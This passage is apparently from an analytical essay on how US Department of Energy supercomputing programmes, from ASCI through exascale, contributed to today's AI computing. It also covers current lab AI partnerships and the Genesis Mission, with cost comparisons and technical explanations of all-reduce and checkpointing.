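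IBM won contracts worth a total of $325 million to build Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore, and NVIDIA graphics chips provided most of the speed of both machines. Intel and Cray were to build Aurora at Argonne by 2018, with a peak of 180 petaflop/s. When Intel cancelled the processor, the Department of Energy again accepted a delay and a new design instead of enforcing the original terms. The redesigned Aurora was much faster and passed an exaflop/s on Linpack in 2024.

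A second joint purchase, CORAL-2, produced Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore. Cray won both contracts in 2019, the year HPE bought it, and both machines use AMD chips. El Capitan's MI300A processors each combine an ordinary processor and a graphics processor in one package with shared memory, so a program does not have to copy data between them. AMD first worked on the idea under FastForward and DesignForward, more than ten years before Livermore had the finished machine.

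| Machine | Year | Approximate cost ($ million) | Linpack speed (teraflop/s) | Cost per teraflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2000 | 100 | 7.2 | $14 million |
| Purple | 2005 | under 150 | 75.8 | $2 million |
| Sierra | 2018 | at most 160 | 94,640 | $1,700 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 600 | 1,809,000 | $330 |

Sierra's cost is taken as half its joint price with Summit, which probably overstates it because Summit was larger. El Capitan is 19 times as fast as Sierra, but on these figures it cost nearly four times as much, so performance per dollar improved only about fivefold. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts, so it needs about 1/140 as much energy per operation as Roadrunner did.

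Machines took about half of exascale spending, compared with 15% under ASCI. Reed and colleagues count $1.8 billion for the Exascale Computing Project, which covered programs, software and PathForward, and about the same amount for the machines. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the weapons laboratories' regular budgets paid for much of their programming. But the laboratories also had MPI, solvers and file systems from the ASCI years, so they did not have to start again.

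El Capitan led the Top500 from November 2024 until June 2026, when the Chinese machine LineShine replaced it. On the November 2026 list, LineShine is first at 2.198 exaflop/s and El Capitan second at 1.809 (TOP500, 2026). Frontier, Aurora and Germany's JUPITER Booster follow (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026), and the United States has 163 machines on the list to China's 18.

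LineShine has no graphics chips. Its designers used a Chinese processor with 304 cores because American export controls kept them from buying NVIDIA's or AMD's products, according to the Chinese news article *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (Weng, 2026). LineShine also shows the limits of the TOP500 list as a guide to national strength. The list, which made ASCI's success so visible, no longer includes most of the largest computers. China had stopped submitting machines, and AI and cloud companies "really never started", according to Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked for an Energy Department centre and for Microsoft (Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*). Only 27 machines were new in November 2026, the fewest ever.

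### Slurm and Lustre

An AI cluster resembles an ASCI machine in outline, but only some of its parts came from ASCI. It has thousands of nodes, a fast network, shared storage and a scheduler, and its processors spend a lot of time exchanging data.

Slurm, the job scheduler that Livermore began writing with ASCI money, is the clearest example of what ASCI passed on. On 15 December 2025 NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). In its announcement, NVIDIA called Slurm part of the critical infrastructure for generative AI and said that developers of large models use it to manage training. It also promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral.

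The promise matters because NVIDIA sells most of the chips used for AI, and its competitors' customers use Slurm too. If NVIDIA favoured its own hardware, other users could maintain their own version of the code, as Lustre's users prepared to do in 2010, but they would have to replace the people who know it best. Livermore would be less affected because El Capitan uses Flux, a newer scheduler that the laboratory wrote itself.

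AI companies could have run large clusters without Slurm. In 2021, OpenAI described running a 7,500-node cluster with Kubernetes, which Google engineers had created for ordinary online services. Slurm probably saved AI developers time, especially those who had learned it at universities.

Lustre is likewise one of several good options for AI companies, whereas in 2003 Livermore had few options that were both open and fast enough. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out Lustre storage and recommend it for AI training, but Google and Meta use their own file systems for much of their work, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote one for its clusters. The weapons programme also kept supporting storage research through FastForward, whose first contractors included Whamcloud, a company founded to look after Lustre.

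### Adding up results across thousands of chips

In the simplest way of training a model on many chips, each chip has a full copy of the model and a different set of examples. It calculates how every number in the model should change to improve the model's answers on those examples. The chips then average their results, so that all the copies change in the same way, and go on to the next set. The averaging step is called an *all-reduce*, the same type of operation that took up more than half of SAGE's time on Q.

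Suppose 1,000 chips each have a list of 1,000 numbers, and all of them need the total of the lists. If every chip sends its list to one chip, that chip has to receive 999,000 numbers and then send out the same amount. A ring divides the work evenly:

1. Each chip cuts its list into 1,000 pieces, here of one number each, and sends one piece to the next chip in the ring.
2. The next chip adds its own value for that piece and passes the sum on. After 999 rounds, each chip has the finished total for one piece.
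3. The chips pass the finished totals round the ring for another 999 rounds, until every chip has all of them.

Each chip sends 1,998 numbers, less than twice the length of its list. The amount per chip stays below that limit however many chips there are, which is why the method suits AI models with billions of numbers.

Two computer scientists at Florida State University published this method for MPI programs in 2009. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu applied it to AI training in 2017 and described it as a technique from supercomputing. NVIDIA's communication library offers the same operations as MPI, mostly under the same names. OpenAI's largest jobs in 2021 used MPI.

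AI training inherited its communication methods from scientific computing, but ASCI's part in this was limited because MPI came from outside the programme. ASCI added experience with running thousands of processors together. Small delays slow AI training just as they slowed the SAGE code on ASCI Q, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

### Saving restart points

A training run also has to save its state regularly, as weapons simulations do. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 NVIDIA chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Each time, the team had to restart from the last saved copy.

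Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. In 1974, John Young published a rule that the best interval between saves is about the square root of twice the saving time multiplied by the average time between failures. If a save takes five minutes and something fails every 180 minutes on average, the best interval is √(2 × 5 × 180), or about 42 minutes. The run then loses about 12% of its time to saving and another 12% to repeated work. If a save takes ten seconds, the best interval falls to about eight minutes and the total loss to about 4%.

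This is why ASCI paid for fast storage. John Daly of Los Alamos published a more accurate version of the rule in 2006, when the laboratories were planning machines with far more parts that could fail. But saving restart points is much older than ASCI, and AI developers would have seen the need for it when a long run first crashed. The laboratories mainly contributed better methods and faster storage.

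### InfiniBand

NVIDIA bought Mellanox, the main maker of InfiniBand equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020 and has sold its networks for many AI clusters. The common Linux software that the Energy Department helped start lets one node read another's memory with very little help from either operating system, which saves time on every exchange.

The software is useful beyond InfiniBand, because some fast Ethernet networks use it too. Meta has trained AI models on both InfiniBand and Ethernet clusters, and xAI chose Ethernet for Colossus, its very large cluster in Memphis. The department's funding came early, but it was small compared with what manufacturers have since spent on these networks.

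### From Brook to CUDA

Programmers use NVIDIA's chips for AI mostly through CUDA, software that lets them run general calculations on graphics chips. CUDA grew out of Brook, a language that Ian Buck and others developed at Stanford. Scientists who wanted to use a graphics card for physics previously had to represent their numbers as parts of a picture, but Brook let them write something closer to ordinary code. NVIDIA hired Buck in 2004 and released CUDA in 2007.

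ASCI supported the Stanford group where Buck developed Brook. Buck also co-wrote WireGL, which became the basis for the ASCI-funded graphics software Chromium. ASCI's university alliances also supported Merrimac, a Stanford design for a supercomputer that scientists would have programmed in a version of Brook. Brook's other backers included DARPA and chip companies, so ASCI was probably one sponsor among several. NVIDIA then funded CUDA for years before AI made it profitable, a much bigger risk than any of the grants.

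Buck now runs NVIDIA's supercomputing and data-centre business. When Los Alamos began running advanced AI models on its Venado computer, NNSA quoted him calling the machine "a frontier AI factory".

### The chips, the data centres and the methods

Gamers paid for most of the development of graphics chips. ASCI's graphics clusters contained hundreds of PCs at a time when NVIDIA was selling millions of graphics cards.

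xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while CORAL-2 took years. *Colossus versus El Capitan*, an article on John D. Cook's website, attributes some of that speed to earlier government investment in suppliers' hardware and software. It also credits Oak Ridge with putting NVIDIA "on the map for supercomputing" by buying Titan, which it calls the first NVIDIA-powered petascale machine. But Titan was installed in 2012, and China's Tianhe-1A, with more than 7,000 NVIDIA chips, had already passed two petaflop/s and led the Top500 in November 2010.

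Public contracts gave NVIDIA demanding early customers, but they cannot have paid for much of its technology. If NVIDIA had received a fifth of all the money in the five exascale funding rounds, it would have received about $90 million over eight years, or $11 million a year. It was already spending more than $1 billion a year on research in 2012.

The government probably made more difference to AMD. The company lost money for much of the 2010s and sold almost no graphics chips for data centres. Frontier and El Capitan brought it two very large orders. Mike Schulte of AMD told the Exascale Computing Project that working with the laboratories had shaped the company's open-source software, though he has an interest in praising a customer. The MI300X, a close relative of El Capitan's chip, became AMD's first big success in the AI market. AMD might have entered that market anyway once AI demand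 grew, but it would have started later and with less experience.

The cloud companies developed their data centres for search, shopping and advertising long before they trained large AI models in them. Google also designed its own AI chips. University and company researchers developed the machine-learning methods, mostly without supercomputers. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current wave of AI, in under a week on two gaming graphics cards. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

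### Who leads now?

ASCI spent $5.2 billion in its first ten years, by Larzelere's count. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion in total that year, mostly in AI data centres. At that rate, they would match ASCI's ten-year spending in three days, or in under a week after adjusting ASCI's total for inflation.

The government has also become a less important customer. ASCI's planned spending on computers was about 4% of the worldwide market for scientific supercomputing in 1997. The three exascale machines cost $300 million to $400 million a year while the department was buying them, about 0.05% of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. The two markets are not the same, since the companies spend much of that money on buildings and power, but a chip maker deciding what to design next will consider the larger buyers first.

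Computing power has moved in the same direction. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world's installed AI chips are equivalent to more than 15 million of NVIDIA's H100s, and that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, as Weng reports. El Capitan, one of the world's two fastest scientific computers, has 44,544 processors, each roughly comparable to an H100 for AI work. That is about 0.3% of the world's AI computing power.

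The Department of Energy proposed an AI programme called FASST, with an initial budget of about $12 billion. Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt*, argued that the department had set the direction of supercomputing in earlier decades, but in AI it would have to "jump on a train that is already moving". Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026), in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, similarly argue that generative AI has shifted the centre of advanced computing to the largest cloud companies.

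The laboratories still have some influence over designs. AMD is making a version of its new AI chips, the MI430, that keeps features useful for traditional scientific work, and Oak Ridge will use it. Kyle Lamb, a former Los Alamos engineer now at the storage company VAST Data, said in Fierce Network's *Here's why the US DoE is a hotbed of AI activity* that suppliers still treat the Department of Energy as a "proving ground" before they sell to businesses. His company sells to the laboratories, but his point fits ASCI's history, when Livermore's engineers found faults that other customers would otherwise have run into later.

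### Who pays for the laboratories' AI machines?

In late October 2025 the department announced nine new supercomputers at three laboratories. The table lists the main ones, with dates from Zhang (2025), *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*.

| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Planned date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Early 2026 | AI for fusion, materials and other research |
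| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Delivery in 2028 | Successor to Frontier |
| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | 2026 | AI for research, with 10,000 chips |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA, Oracle | Not announced | AI for research, with 100,000 chips |
| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE, NVIDIA | 2027 | Nuclear weapons |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, NVIDIA | 2027 | Unclassified research |

The department hosts Lux and Discovery, the companies supply the machines and the capital, and both sides use them, an official told Cherney (2025) in *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*. The official expected many more such deals. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had offered companies the laboratories' land and scientists and asked what arrangement would suit both sides. He also said one partnership would supply computing power "next week that already exists",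 according to FedScoop.

ASCI, by contrast, paid for its machines, and the laboratories decided who used them. When a company owns the machine, the public spends less at the start and takes less of the risk if the technology fails. The public also has less control, because a laboratory that has not bought a machine cannot withhold payment the way Livermore did with White.

Outsiders cannot judge how good the deals are for the public. The companies and laboratories have not disclosed how they split the cost, and spokespeople gave Zhang no further details. Formal ownership is also unclear, although Lockwood lists Lux and Solstice as Oracle cloud machines, which suggests that Oracle will own and run them. The division of computing time matters most, because if a company can sell most of the hours to its own customers, the department has mainly supplied a site and electricity.

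Los Alamos has kept closer to the old model. Mission and Vision depended on money from Congress when the lab announced them, and both will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026). Mission has ASCI's original purpose, assessing weapons without nuclear tests. The day after Los Alamos announced it, President Donald Trump said he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Wright said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

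The advertised speeds are hard to compare with those of older machines. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports that Solstice and Equinox together should reach 2,200 exaflop/s of "AI performance". That is over 1,200 times El Capitan's Linpack speed, but it counts operations on numbers of about four bits, while Linpack uses 64-bit numbers. On 64-bit numbers, the same 110,000 chips would have a peak of perhaps 4 or 5 exaflop/s. AI models tolerate rough arithmetic, but most weapons and climate calculations do not.

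### The Genesis Mission

The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It also covers weapons, since the department wants AI to help it understand how ageing warheads behave, Scientific American reports.

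By July 2026 the Genesis Mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had announced over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). ASCI spent about as much in its first decade, before adjusting for inflation. By October the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

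It is uncertain how much of the Genesis money is new. Lockwood writes that Genesis began without extra funds and that the department applied the Genesis label to existing research. For example, a $320 million package in December 2025 included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that dates from 2001. He also believes that a $293 million competition in March 2026 used money from other offices' research budgets. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds. Lockwood's example is convincing for the December package, but it does not show where the $5 billion announced later came from. ASCI had a clearer start because Congress gave it its own budget line.

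In October 2026, eleven companies also promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). This included $1 billion from NVIDIA, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, with Google and Anthropic also contributing. Under ASCI's PathForward contracts, by contrast, the government had paid the companies.

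The $2.4 billion probably overstates what the companies are giving up, because they set the value of their credits and honouring them costs less than that. Scientists who build their methods around a company's tools may also have to buy those tools later. Lockwood notes that research teams essentially had to include an industry partner to apply for the March money, and Wilkinson reports that this was a firm rule for large teams. Companies made up the largest group of participants in the first awards.

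According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, the partnerships are an opportunity to strengthen defence research, but closer ties make any theft of intellectual property more damaging. ASCI kept its suppliers away from most secret work by giving them test programs. That separation is harder to maintain when the supplier's own AI model has to read the data.

### Exascale as a model for public AI

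People who want a large public AI programme tend to cite the exascale project, rather than ASCI, as their model. Rick Stevens of Argonne told an advisory committee that the department could use its experience organising big teams and running exascale machines to develop AI tools for all its work. He thought the programme could be "several times or more the scale" of the exascale project, according to AIP. He argued that only the department and NNSA could combine AI research with science, energy and national security, though he doubted that the department should lead on regulating AI.

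Stevens's laboratory would receive some of the money. The weapons laboratories were in the same position when they estimated that they needed 100 teraflop/s. His case is good where the work needs secret data, scientific instruments or results that no company can sell. It is weaker for building general AI models, because companies already have far more chips and can pay far higher salaries.

Dongarra, Reed and Gannon propose a narrower goal. A version of their paper, *Ride the Wave*, calls for a national "moonshot" to cut the energy needed for each validated scientific result to about a hundredth of today's level through better memory, networks and software. Because the target counts only results that scientists have checked, a faster machine alone could not meet it. The proposal is closer to what ASCI did well, because it would pay for technology that scientists need and AI companies may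 not develop. All three have spent their careers in scientific computing and would like to see the field funded.
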